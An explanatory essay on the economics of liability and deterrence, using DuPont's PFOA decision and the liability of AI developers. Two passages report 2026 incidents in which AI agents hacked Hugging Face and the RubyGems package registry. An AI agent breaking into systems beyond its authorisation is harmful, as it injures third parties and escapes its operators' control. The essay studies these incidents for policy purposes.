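# Why organisations keep deploying AI systems whose risks they have documented

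## When continuing with a known risk makes sense for the organisation but not for society

Organisations often continue an activity, and sometimes expand it, after their own staff or an outside evaluator has documented its dangers. This can be reasonable, since nearly every activity carries some risk and stopping has drawbacks too, but it can also benefit the organisation only because other people bear most of the damage. Economists and legal scholars have tried to tell these cases apart since about 1970, chiefly by asking when the prospect of having to pay for harm leads those who cause it to prevent it.

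Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities, publish much of what they find, and release the models. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, found several conditions in the industry that push firms towards too little care, including a race for market share and the fact that safety research also benefits rivals that did not pay for it.

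### Risk, harm and who bears the cost

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a solvent in a storage tank or a worn length of rail. Harm is the injury, illness or loss that results if something goes wrong. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Its simplest measure, expected harm, multiplies the two, so a 1% chance each year of $1m in damage is an expected harm of $10,000 a year. A documented risk is a hazard that the organisation, or an evaluator it knows of, has identified in writing, whether or not anyone has quantified it. The organisation need not be sure of the harm. DuPont's managers, for instance, knew that a chemical used to make Teflon was toxic and had reached local drinking water, but its exact effects on the neighbours remained uncertain.

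The private cost of an activity is what the organisation itself pays, including wages, materials, precautions and any compensation. An external cost is harm that falls on people other than the organisation and its customers. Social cost is the total of all costs, whoever bears them, with each counted once. Customers can respond to danger by paying less, but neighbours who buy nothing from the organisation cannot. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, shows that a seller whose customers can see how risky its product is will take proper care even if no one ever sues. This no longer holds when customers cannot tell one firm's product from another's, or when they underestimate the danger.

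Care level is how cautiously someone does something, and activity level is how much of it they do. In Trout's example of driving, care is the driver's caution on each mile and activity is the number of miles driven. The law mostly regulates care. Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require. An operator that takes the required care therefore pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and has no reason to consider them when deciding how much to do.

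An organisation can follow every safety rule and still do a dangerous activity more often than is good for society. Suppose a haulier spends $100 on precautions for each trip with a dangerous load, and each trip still carries $40 of expected harm to people along the road. Four possible trips would earn $200, $150, $120 and $90. The haulier makes the first three, since each earns more than the $100 it spends. Only the first two are worthwhile for society, because the third earns $120 against a full cost of $140. Under strict liability, the haulier would have to pay for all the harm it caused, however careful it was, so it would make only two trips.

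### When continuing is justified

Economists usually judge an activity by the benefits people derive from it minus the losses it causes. Shavell (1980) adopted this measure in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* and expressly set aside who gains and who loses. Becker (1974) applied similar reasoning to law-breaking in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, and measured the net damage from offences as the harm to others minus the gain to the offenders. Neither standard requires zero harm. Becker asked how many offences society should permit, since catching every offender would cost more than it saved.

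On a cost-benefit view, an organisation is justified in continuing with a documented risk if the benefits exceed all the costs, including external ones, and it has taken every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Arguments about whether a product is worth having can easily overlook the second condition. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) shows why it matters in a case of chemical pollution. Where controls cost far less than the damage, continuing with them is better than either stopping or continuing without them, and nobody has to settle what the product is worth.

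The calculations are open to dispute because they require putting a price on deaths. Shapira and Zingales report that the US Environmental Protection Agency valued preventing one death at $9.1m in 2009, while an earlier review of such estimates gave a median of about $7m. Choosing one figure over the other could change a close decision, but it hardly matters for the many decisions that are not close.

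Even when total benefits exceed total losses, the people who bear the losses can end up worse off, so the test also needs a condition about them. Shapira and Zingales contrast smokers, who presumably know that cigarettes are dangerous and smoke anyway, with people who unknowingly drink a factory's chemical in their tap water. The people exposed to a risk should have a say in it, but deciding how much is hard, because if each of them had a veto, nobody could build a railway. In practice they have a say collectively, through legislatures, licensing hearings or the courts, or individually, by moving away or demanding payment. All of these require people to know about the risk, so secrecy does further damage by denying them a say.

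Continuing with a known risk does not make sense for society if the total costs exceed the total benefits, if the organisation skips a precaution worth more than it costs, or if the people in danger have had neither information about the risk nor any means of acting on it. In either of the first two cases, the decision is harmful on balance. If only the third applies, the decision is unfair even when the benefits outweigh the costs, though economists who look only at totals would not count this against the organisation.

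### The organisation's own calculation

An organisation that looks only at its own accounts sets the price of a precaution against the bill it expects to receive if it goes without. Becker's essay supplies the starting point. He assumed that a person commits an offence when it promises more than the alternatives would, after allowing for the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. For someone who neither fears nor enjoys risk, the deterrent is simply the chance multiplied by the punishment. Shavell's work on accidents adds that injurers sometimes escape liability and that nobody can pay out more than they own. With insurance and delay added, the organisation skips the precaution when:

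c > p × d × min(L, A) × (1 − s) / (1 + r)^T

This formula combines and simplifies Becker's and Shavell's models; neither of them wrote it in this form. On the left, c is the yearly cost of the precaution. On the right, p is how much the precaution would reduce the yearly chance of harm, and d is the chance that the organisation is held liable if harm occurs. L is the damages, assumed to equal the full harm, A is the assets at stake, and min(L, A) is the smaller of the two.

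The letter s is the share of the loss that others absorb without charging the organisation. Ordinary insurance need not count towards s. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe its client's precautions and price the policy accordingly, the client pays for the expected harm through the premium and still chooses the right level of care. The organisation's interests diverge from society's when the premium does not depend on its conduct, or when a government covers the loss for free.

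The last part, (1 + r)^T, accounts for delay. T is the number of years before the organisation pays, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return it could earn on the money until then. At 10%, a dollar due in ten years costs about 39 cents today, because 39 cents invested at that rate grows to about a dollar by then.

Suppose a firm's activity has a 1% chance each year of causing $50bn of harm. The firm has $20bn of assets and a 50% chance of being liable. It would pay ten years after the harm, it discounts future payments at 10% a year, and others would absorb half of the loss.

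| Factor applied | Expected cost of one year without the precaution |
|---|---|
| Full expected harm (1% of $50bn) | $500m |
| Liability follows only half the time | $250m |
| The firm has $20bn, not $50bn | $100m |
| Payment comes after ten years | about $39m |
| Others absorb half | about $19m |

Suppose a precaution would remove the danger entirely for $60m a year. Society would benefit, because the precaution would prevent $500m of expected harm. The firm would avoid only a $19m bill, so it doesn't take the precaution. It can make this choice while fully understanding the risk and calculating correctly.

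With these numbers, the firm skips the precaution when any three of the four factors apply, but not when only two do. The delay looks decisive in the table, where it cuts the bill from $100m to $39m, only because it comes third, and the order is arbitrary. If the delay came first and others then absorbed half, the bill would still be about $96m, and it would drop below $60m only when the doubt about liability was added.

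Fixing any one of these factors would not change the decision either. Making liability certain would raise the bill to about $39m, and ending the free cover would have the same effect. The bill would be $48m with assets of $50bn, and $50m if payment were immediate. All of these are below $60m, but fixing any two factors would take the bill above that. In a case like this, there is no point in asking which single incentive caused the decision.

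The factors also undermine the remedies for one another. When injurers sometimes escape liability, Shavell proposes raising the damages for those who are held liable, so that if liability follows only half the time, the award doubles. Here that would mean damages of $100bn, which would not change the calculation of a firm that owns $20bn. Becker's argument has the same problem. Catching more offenders takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs the public almost nothing, so he argued that the cheapest policy for offenders indifferent to risk is a tiny chance of a huge fine, but this works only if the offender can pay it.

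The formula assumes one size of harm, but real accidents vary, and the limit on assets matters only for the largest. It also treats the factors as independent, though a disaster is probably easier to trace to its source than a slow leak, and more likely to bring government money. Some harms, such as cancers, are slow to appear, so society's side of the comparison needs discounting too, at a rate people dispute. As Shapira and Zingales stress, the decision depends on the figures managers believed when they made it, and those beliefs can be wrong. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed companies. An overconfident manager underestimates p and may skip a precaution that would have been worthwhile even for the firm alone.

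Liability law can also make firms too cautious. Shavell shows that when courts misjudge how careful a defendant was, firms may take excessive care to avoid a mistaken verdict. Damages that exceed the harm discourage useful activity when the injurer had no chance of escaping liability. Under such law, a company may hold back a product that society would be better off having.

### Where revenue and competition enter

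The cost c includes equipment, staff and, when the precaution is a postponement or a narrower release, the profit the organisation gives up in the meantime. The same comparison applies to the activity as a whole, so the organisation continues as long as the gain from deploying exceeds what it spends on care plus the liability it expects to pay. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh liability even if the organisation must pay in full and promptly.

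Competition increases what a firm loses by delaying deployment. A firm without rivals that delays a product by three months mostly makes the same sales three months later, but a firm with rivals may permanently lose customers to them. Competitive pressure is this additional incentive to deploy, which exists only because others may deploy.

The firm's loss from a precaution can be larger or smaller than society's. Suppose the $60m precaution consists of $10m of testing and $50m of profit lost during the testing, and that $40m of the profit goes to rivals selling something equivalent. The firm loses $60m, but society loses only about $20m, because the $40m has moved to other firms. However, buyers often value a product at more than its price, and Shapira and Zingales note that a full count of benefits would add this surplus to the maker's profit. If no rival offers an equivalent during the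 delay, the delay may therefore cost society more than it costs the firm.

The pause also prevents less harm than p suggests if a competitor releases an equally dangerous product in the meantime, though the pausing firm still avoids being sued over that harm. Much of the dispute over competitive pressure depends on how often this happens, which is an empirical question about particular markets.

### Litigation, regulation and reputation

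Shapira and Zingales name three outside restraints that should bring the organisation's calculation closer to society's. The first, litigation, is already in the formula because it is what makes the organisation pay. Shavell argues that it requires little from the state, since under strict liability a court has to measure only the harm that occurred, and the victims, who often know best who hurt them, bring the case. But litigation is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. People whose losses are smaller than the cost of suing will usually not sue, which lowers d.

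Regulation can take effect before anyone is hurt. A rule that requires the $60m precaution, with a fine for omitting it, works without an accident, without proof of what caused one, and regardless of whether the firm could pay the claims. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and the firm usually knows more about that. Shavell also observes that regulators, like courts applying the negligence rule, tend to regulate how carefully firms carry out an activity but not how much of it they do. A yearly charge equal to the expected harm, $500m in the example, would influence both. It requires an official estimate of p, however, and governments use such charges much less than liability or rules.

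An organisation can lose customers, recruits and investors when people learn what it did. Shapira and Zingales add this reputational loss to the legal damages and multiply the sum by the chance of detection. They conclude that reputation deters best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and poorly when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

Lawsuits, inspections and bad press all depend on someone outside the organisation learning of the danger, and the people who first learn of a documented risk are often those who would pay for the precaution. This weakens the case for relying on these pressures together, which many experts expect to restrain organisations even where each is weak, since a captured regulator does not stop a lawsuit and a slow lawsuit does not stop bad press. In a 2022 survey that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% of leading financial economists rejected the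 idea that profit maximisation creates significant external costs, and 30% accepted it.

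## Deferred liability: when damages are paid decades after the decision

Deferred liability is legal responsibility that courts or regulators enforce, if at all, years after the decision that caused the harm. In the organisation's calculation, the delay before payment (T) and the doubt about whether liability will follow (d) both weaken the deterrent.

Delaying damages can reduce their expected present cost as much as making them less likely. At a discount rate of 9.8%, a company certain to pay in 25 years has about as much financial reason to take care as one with a one-in-ten chance of paying the same amount immediately.

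Discounting and the chance of escaping liability need different remedies. If courts added compound interest to every award at the company's own discount rate, the delay would no longer reduce the present value of the damages, because the award would grow as fast as the discount shrank it. But interest doesn't help victims who never learn what made them ill. Long delays also make liability less likely, since witnesses die, companies discard records, and defendants can point to other possible causes of an old illness.

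If an organisation and society use the same discount rate, only the delay between the harm and the payment weakens the organisation's incentive to prevent the harm. The time a disease takes to appear does not weaken it, because society discounts late harm too.

### What DuPont knew in 1984

Shapira and Zingales reconstructed one such decision from thousands of internal documents that plaintiffs obtained in lawsuits. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. By 2003, its West Virginia plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the Ohio River, unmarked landfills and the air.

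By the early 1960s, the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1979, its laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. By then its scientists also understood that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body, so small doses could cause harm that stayed hidden for decades.

In 1981, 3M, which supplied the chemical, told DuPont that exposed rat fetuses had developed eye defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but DuPont's guidelines treated a rate of one in five as alarming. DuPont moved women out of the unit and did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

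In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their own homes and from public fountains, and the samples contained PFOA. That May, nine business unit heads met with the chief toxicologist and other staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but cut emissions with an incinerator, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but feared losing a very profitable business. They carried on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled its production of PFOA.

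### What each option was worth

DuPont's managers estimated that replacing PFOA would put $100m to $200m of profit a year at risk. Shapira and Zingales assumed that this profit would grow with inflation until 2013 and discounted it at 17.1% a year, which includes an allowance for business risk. This gave a 1984 value of about $1.1bn, the middle of a range from $760m to $1.5bn. They did not include the benefit to people who bought Teflon products.

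The estimate of harm covers only the 70,000 people in the six water districts closest to the plant, and only six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA. It uses the panel's lowest figures, which included 21 extra kidney cancers and about one extra testicular cancer a year. It adds $3.6m in 1984 money for each death to the cost of treatment. The total, $369m, leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of people who survived.

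In their memo on the May meeting, the staff estimated that an incinerator would cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run. Because the running cost is in constant prices, Shapira and Zingales discounted it at 5.6%, which is the 9.8% interest rate on short-term government debt less expected inflation of 4.2%. The total cost was therefore $18.8m in 1984 terms.

On these figures, DuPont should have built the incinerator, which would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented only 6% of the harm. The figures are not enough to conclude that DuPont should have stopped making Teflon, which was worth more than this deliberately low estimate of the harm.

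The company's own accounts differed because it would pay only what courts and regulators eventually demanded. Its main payments up to 2017 were as follows.

| Year | Payment | Amount at the time | Value in 1984 at 9.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Settlement of a class action over drinking water | $107m | $15m |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | about $350m | $49m |
| 2005 | Settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $16.5m | $2m |
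| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal claims | $670m | $31m |
| | Total | about $1.14bn | about $97m |

The last column treats the study and monitoring as a single payment in 2005. Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100m. Skipping the incinerator saved DuPont $18.8m, so it made financial sense if the chance of ever having to pay the $100m was below about 19%.

The threat of damages could not have persuaded DuPont to stop using PFOA altogether. Stopping would have cost about $1.1bn and avoided a bill of $100m, so it would not have paid even if the company had been certain of getting caught.

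### How DuPont came to pay

The story came out because the Tennants, a family of farmers near the plant, sued DuPont after losing their cattle, which had drunk from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont paid so much because of four events that its managers could hardly have expected in 1984.

The Tennants found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He specialised in defending chemical companies, which helped him spot a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. His large firm also paid him a salary through almost 20 years of litigation, whereas most lawyers who represent victims have to finance their own cases. He then obtained emails in which one of DuPont's own lawyers complained that the company would rather save money than do what was right. Handheld devices were new, and even lawyers did not realise that such messages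 stayed on company servers, where an opponent could search them.

The law also changed in the plaintiffs' favour in 1999, when West Virginia's highest court let people claim the cost of medical check-ups from a company that had negligently exposed them to a dangerous substance, even if they were not yet ill. Without that ruling, the neighbours could not have sustained their class action. A case against 3M over the same chemical stalled in Minnesota, where the courts did not recognise such claims.

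Finally, Bilott's team spent $70m from the settlement on research, offering $400 to each resident who took a blood test and gave an interview. About 65,000 took part. The science panel used that evidence to link PFOA to the six diseases, and juries in test trials then ordered DuPont to pay between $1.6m and $12.5m per claim. DuPont settled the rest for $670m. If the four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four was 6.25%, well below 19%.

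DuPont also helped prolong the delay. About 16 years passed between the first public information about PFOA and the 2017 settlement, and in that time the company asked courts to wait for its internal investigations and filed repeated motions and appeals. American courts can award interest for the period before judgment, but most states cap it and most courts award simple interest. Over 33 years at 9.8%, simple interest would multiply a debt by about four and compound interest by about 22. To receive any interest in the test trials, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that DuPont had never considered settling.

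Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had made every payment ten years earlier, the sanctions would have been worth $255m in 1984. Skipping the incinerator would then have made sense only if the chance of paying was below 7.4%. For payments 20 years earlier, they give $746m, but discounting at 9.8% a year gives about $650m, which lowers the threshold to about 3%.

### Why regulators and reputation did not make up for slow courts

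Regulators could have acted without waiting for anyone to fall ill, but they depended largely on companies to report the dangers of older chemicals. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports hard to connect. It had set a community exposure guideline of 1 part per billion, but did not tell the public when it measured higher levels. A team that DuPont and the state regulator appointed together later raised the limit to 150 parts per billion.

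The state official who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy DuPont had hired to carry it out. DuPont also hired two former senior EPA officials to handle its dealings with regulators. It paid the EPA $16.5m for failing to disclose what it knew. That was at most two months' profit from PFOA, based on the managers' 1984 estimate.

Bad publicity came too late to worry the people who had made the decision. Serious press coverage began in 2003, when 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had already died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives and directors of that time and found almost none of them in articles about the scandal. The only executive the press mentioned several times was the chief medical officer, whose department the business heads had overruled. Charles Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later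 became chairman of Bank of America and Shell, and both companies praised his record on sustainability.

The delay mattered even more to managers than to the company. DuPont still existed in 2017 and had to pay, but the people who chose to carry on had almost no chance of suffering for it.

### Does the calculation hold up?

A lower discount rate raises the present value of both distant damages and the cost of running an incinerator for decades, so a fair test has to change both. The published cost of $18.8m assumes that the incinerator would run forever. If it ran only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, the cost would be about $15m. The table below uses the 2013 end date and holds inflation at 4.2%. The highest discount rate in the table is the yield on ten-year government debt on the day of the meeting, which Shapira and Zingales mention in an appendix.

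| Discount rate | Sanctions, 1984 value | Incinerator, 1984 value | Skipping it pays if the chance of paying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $186m | $21m | 11% |
| 9.8% | $97m | $15m | 16% |
| 13.5% | $43m | $11m | 25% |

The decision becomes less attractive at 7%, but the threshold is still above 6.25%. Other errors in the published arithmetic matter less. The components that Shapira and Zingales list give a discount rate for profits of 17.8%, not 17.1%, which would lower the profits by about 5%. They also write that $1bn paid in 2017 was worth $100m in 1984, but at a discount rate of 9.8% it was worth about $46m. DuPont's sanctions were worth about $100m in 1984 only because the company paid two-fifths of the money in 2005.

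The 6.25% probability is harder to defend. DuPont's 2005 payments did not depend on the health study, so they required only three of the four events. They made up about two-thirds of the total in 1984 money. With even odds for each event, the expected bill was about $10m at a discount rate of 9.8%, compared with $15m for the incinerator. At 7%, it was about $19m, compared with $21m.

The even odds are only an illustration, and the four events are just one route to liability. Another lawyer might have found PFOA by a different path, or an employee might have reported it. Almost any event looks improbable if one multiplies the probabilities of each step that led to it. To estimate the risk, a manager in 1984 would have needed the combined chance of all the routes, which nobody can work out from the one that occurred.

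Shapira and Zingales find better evidence in how companies responded to an amnesty. In 1991, the EPA allowed chemical companies to report risks they had previously withheld without facing full penalties. The companies filed 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. So even if the amnesty brought in every missing report, companies had filed only about one in five on time. Some may have reported trivial risks because the penalties were reduced, which would exaggerate how much they had hidden. But even when companies reported a risk to the EPA, this did not necessarily lead to payments to the victims.

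The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all of the damages. By 1984 the plant had been releasing PFOA for 33 years, and DuPont could have faced claims for that pollution even if it had built the incinerator. In that case the incinerator would have saved less than $100m in damages, which makes skipping it more attractive.

The greatest uncertainty is what the executives believed. Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives expected a large penalty, because insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". However, the article dates that phrase to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, and if the later date is correct, the phrase is weak evidence of what the executives believed at the meeting. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", but left out important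 findings. Shapira and Zingales concede that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone. They found real uncertainty about the effects, and repeated decisions to keep using the chemical and not to pay for research that could have settled the question.

The executives may therefore have weighed the penalties and accepted the risk, or they may have persuaded themselves that the danger was small. In either case, the penalties were too small and too distant to change their decision, but larger or earlier penalties would have influenced only executives who had weighed them.

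### How far one case can take the argument

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was an old, wealthy company with an excellent reputation, the type that should behave well according to standard theories. If deterrence failed there, it can presumably fail elsewhere, though they make no claim about how often it does.

Researchers cannot use files released in lawsuits to estimate how often companies knowingly pollute. They can read DuPont's files only because plaintiffs won access to them. Companies that quietly installed an incinerator to prevent pollution have left no such record, and neither have companies that polluted without anyone finding out. Leaving out the first group makes firms look worse than they are, leaving out the second makes them look better, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

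3M had much the same information as DuPont. In the early 2000s it announced that it would phase out PFOA, after one of its employees had reported concerns to the regulator. DuPont responded by making the chemical itself. The contrast fits the idea that companies change course when detection becomes likely, although 3M may also have had less profit at stake.

Beyond the DuPont case, Shapira and Zingales cite a 2023 study by Nathan Atkinson which found that fines do not deter pollution. After they circulated a draft of their paper, other researchers tested and supported their claims about local newspapers and corporate misconduct. Neither finding isolates the effect of delay. The argument that delay is itself a cause rests on the DuPont example and on discounting, which applies to any company that weighs future costs against present ones.

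### Which harms from AI arrive late

Some of the harms that worry AI developers come to light within weeks. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. A Senate hearing on the breach followed on 30 September, less than three months later (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

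Tracing an attack to an AI developer can take time. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, covers a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers later tied the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai", and OpenAI said it was investigating. Without such clues, the victim of an attack by an agent might never learn whom to sue.

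For harms like these, T is short and d is the main uncertainty. If a lawsuit takes three years, discounting at 10% a year reduces the expected bill by a quarter, whereas a 50% chance of escaping liability halves it. Delay matters more to a company with a higher discount rate. If investors expect a 25% annual return, as they might from a young firm, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 11 cents today.

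Other harms build up slowly or are hard to trace to a cause, as PFOA's were. Families have brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, note that these suits, and others for defamation, were under way in June 2026 and that one case had ended in a settlement. Unlike DuPont's neighbours, who did not know what was in their water, the families know which chatbot their relative used, but they still have to persuade a court that it contributed to the death.

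The law itself can cause a long delay, as it has with social media. Since 1996, Section 230 has generally protected American platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy report that courts have recently begun to get round it in cases about addictive design and child exploitation by treating the service's design as a defective product. For companies that built such features in the meantime, much of the delay came from this legal protection rather than from secrecy.

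AI developers probably cannot count on the same protection. According to Schonander and MacCarthy, most people accept that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, because the company's own model produces part of the content. Developers also publish many of their models' dangerous abilities, so outsiders learn about them sooner. In these respects, an AI company has less reason than DuPont had in 1984 to expect decades to pass before it has to pay damages.

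### Who is responsible for what an agent does

The main legal uncertainty is who pays. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be. Both the developer and the customer shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other.

Much depends on whether a court treats an agent as a product or a service. People hurt by a service usually have to prove negligence, but those hurt by a defective product can often sue its maker without doing so. In disputes over a product's design, they may still have to show that a safer design was available. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, argued that agents are products and that their makers should pay when a faulty one does damage. The objection is that an agent's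 behaviour also depends on the instructions and access its user gives it, which the maker does not control.

A third option is to treat the agent like an employee, since employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that employers are liable only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. An agent with no legal duties cannot commit one, so a court would have to imagine how a person would have behaved in its place.

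Developers can also shift the cost by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can settle which of the two pays, but they do not bind a third party whose systems the AI has damaged, because that party never signed them.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, consider existing law more effective than new rules. On 9 October 2026 the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the purpose. If so, the threat of damages would be uncertain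 even for harms that are discovered immediately.

### Liability bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would make developers more likely to pay damages. None had passed by mid-October 2026. At that point Congress had not enacted any federal AI law and would not sit again until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

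Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage could also be liable. A developer's own published tests could prove that it knew, which could affect what companies choose to write down. The bill covers hacking, so it would do little for the families in the wrongful-death suits. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen if the bill passed.

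On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Third parties matter most for deterrence because they bear the external costs.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, published a much broader draft in March. It would let people sue developers for negligence or under strict liability, and claim for psychological anguish as well as physical injury and financial loss, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which could undo some of the terms that shift responsibility to customers.

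The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would allow product liability claims against developers for defective design or failure to warn. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* states that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, whenever the harm or the conduct took place. If it passed, a developer releasing a model today could be sued under rules that do not yet exist, much as DuPont ended up paying under a West Virginia ruling made 15 years after its decision. That possibility gives developers a reason to take care now, but only if they think the bill might pass, and it leaves them unsure how much care would be enough.

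ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that gives developers immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and publish information about their practices. In a case like DuPont's, where the neighbours did not know that the chemical existed, early disclosure might have prevented more harm than a small chance of having to pay damages 33 years later. The exchange looks worse for attacks by AI agents, because the victims often find out quickly and would give up a claim they could bring within months.

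## Capped liability: harms larger than the organisation can pay for

An organisation is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so victims may never collect the damages a court awards. Lawyers sometimes use the term only for defendants who own nothing. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applies it to anyone who could not pay in full, so even a company with billions in assets is judgment-proof for a large enough accident.

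Compound interest can make up for a delay in paying, but not for a cap on what the organisation can pay, because it only adds to a bill the organisation cannot meet. An insurer has agreed to pay for losses and may charge a premium that reflects the danger, but when an uninsured organisation runs out of money, the victims bear the rest of the loss.

### Shavell's argument

In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000. Shavell concludes that such people take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity.

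Suppose a firm owns $20m and runs a plant where an accident would do $100m of damage to the neighbours. The firm is strictly liable, has no insurance and considers only its expected costs. It can choose between three levels of care.

| Care | Yearly cost of care | Yearly chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm | Care plus what the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $5m | $1m |
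| Basic | $0.5m | 2% | $2.5m | $0.9m |
| Full | $1.1m | 1% | $2.1m | $1.3m |

The firm's cheapest option is basic care, even though full care would cost society the least. Moving from basic to full care costs $0.6m and prevents $1m of expected harm, but the firm would have paid for only $0.2m of that harm.

If the plant earns $1.5m a year before these costs, the firm keeps it open, because its own costs are $0.9m. Society would be better off if the plant closed, since it costs $2.1m a year even with full care. With basic care, society loses $1m a year.

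Richer firms take more care. With these numbers, a firm with less than about $17m takes none, and a firm takes full care only once it has $60m. In Shavell's model, where care can rise in small steps, a firm that is indifferent to risk takes full care only when its assets match the harm.

Negligence law reduces the problem of too little care. Under it, a firm that takes full care owes nothing even if harm occurs, which is a bigger reward than a lower chance of paying. In the example, full care therefore becomes worthwhile at $30m of assets. But as with the haulier, negligence law doesn't limit how much of the activity the firm carries out.

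MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that this comparison between the two rules depends on whether care costs the firm money or only effort, as Shavell assumed. If care costs money, each dollar the firm spends on it is a dollar that victims cannot collect after an accident, so they bear part of the cost. With a 2% chance of an accident, victims bear only about two cents of each dollar.

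A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure. With basic care, full cover at a fair price would cost this firm $2m a year, but without insurance it expects to pay only $0.4m a year. Firms that dislike risk may still buy cover if their assets would nearly cover the possible harm.

One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. If the premium depended on the firm's precautions, the firm would choose full care, find that the plant costs more than it earns, and close it. If the insurer cannot see the firm's precautions, the firm has no reason to take any, and the insurer will expect that and charge $5m. The plant still closes, but a plant that earned $6m would stay open with no precautions.

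Shavell considers several other remedies, including requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude firms that ought to operate. A chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage while its expected harm is only $100,000, and an owner willing to pay that $100,000 might not have $2m in assets. Courts can also make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which helps if the parent has money and controls what the subsidiary does.

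Economists have studied two of these remedies in practice, using a Texas rule that made oil and gas firms carry financial cover and a US Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the liability of parent companies.

### Texas drillers and the bond requirement

When an oil or gas well stops earning money, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an abandoned well can contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state inherits an "orphan" well. In the late 1990s, three-fifths of Texas operators had annual revenue of about $250,000 or less, in 2010 dollars.

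From March 2002, Texas required every driller to have a bond, a guarantee that pays for cleanup if the driller doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a bond's price depends on the driller's finances and safety record, so the bond works like compulsory insurance with a premium linked to risk.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the timing of the Texas rule to measure its effects. Each operator renews its licence once a year, in a month the regulator assigns, and had to have the bond by its first renewal under the new rule. Similar firms therefore came under the rule at different times during the same year. The online appendix reports the share of firms that left the industry each year, by size.

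| Firms by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

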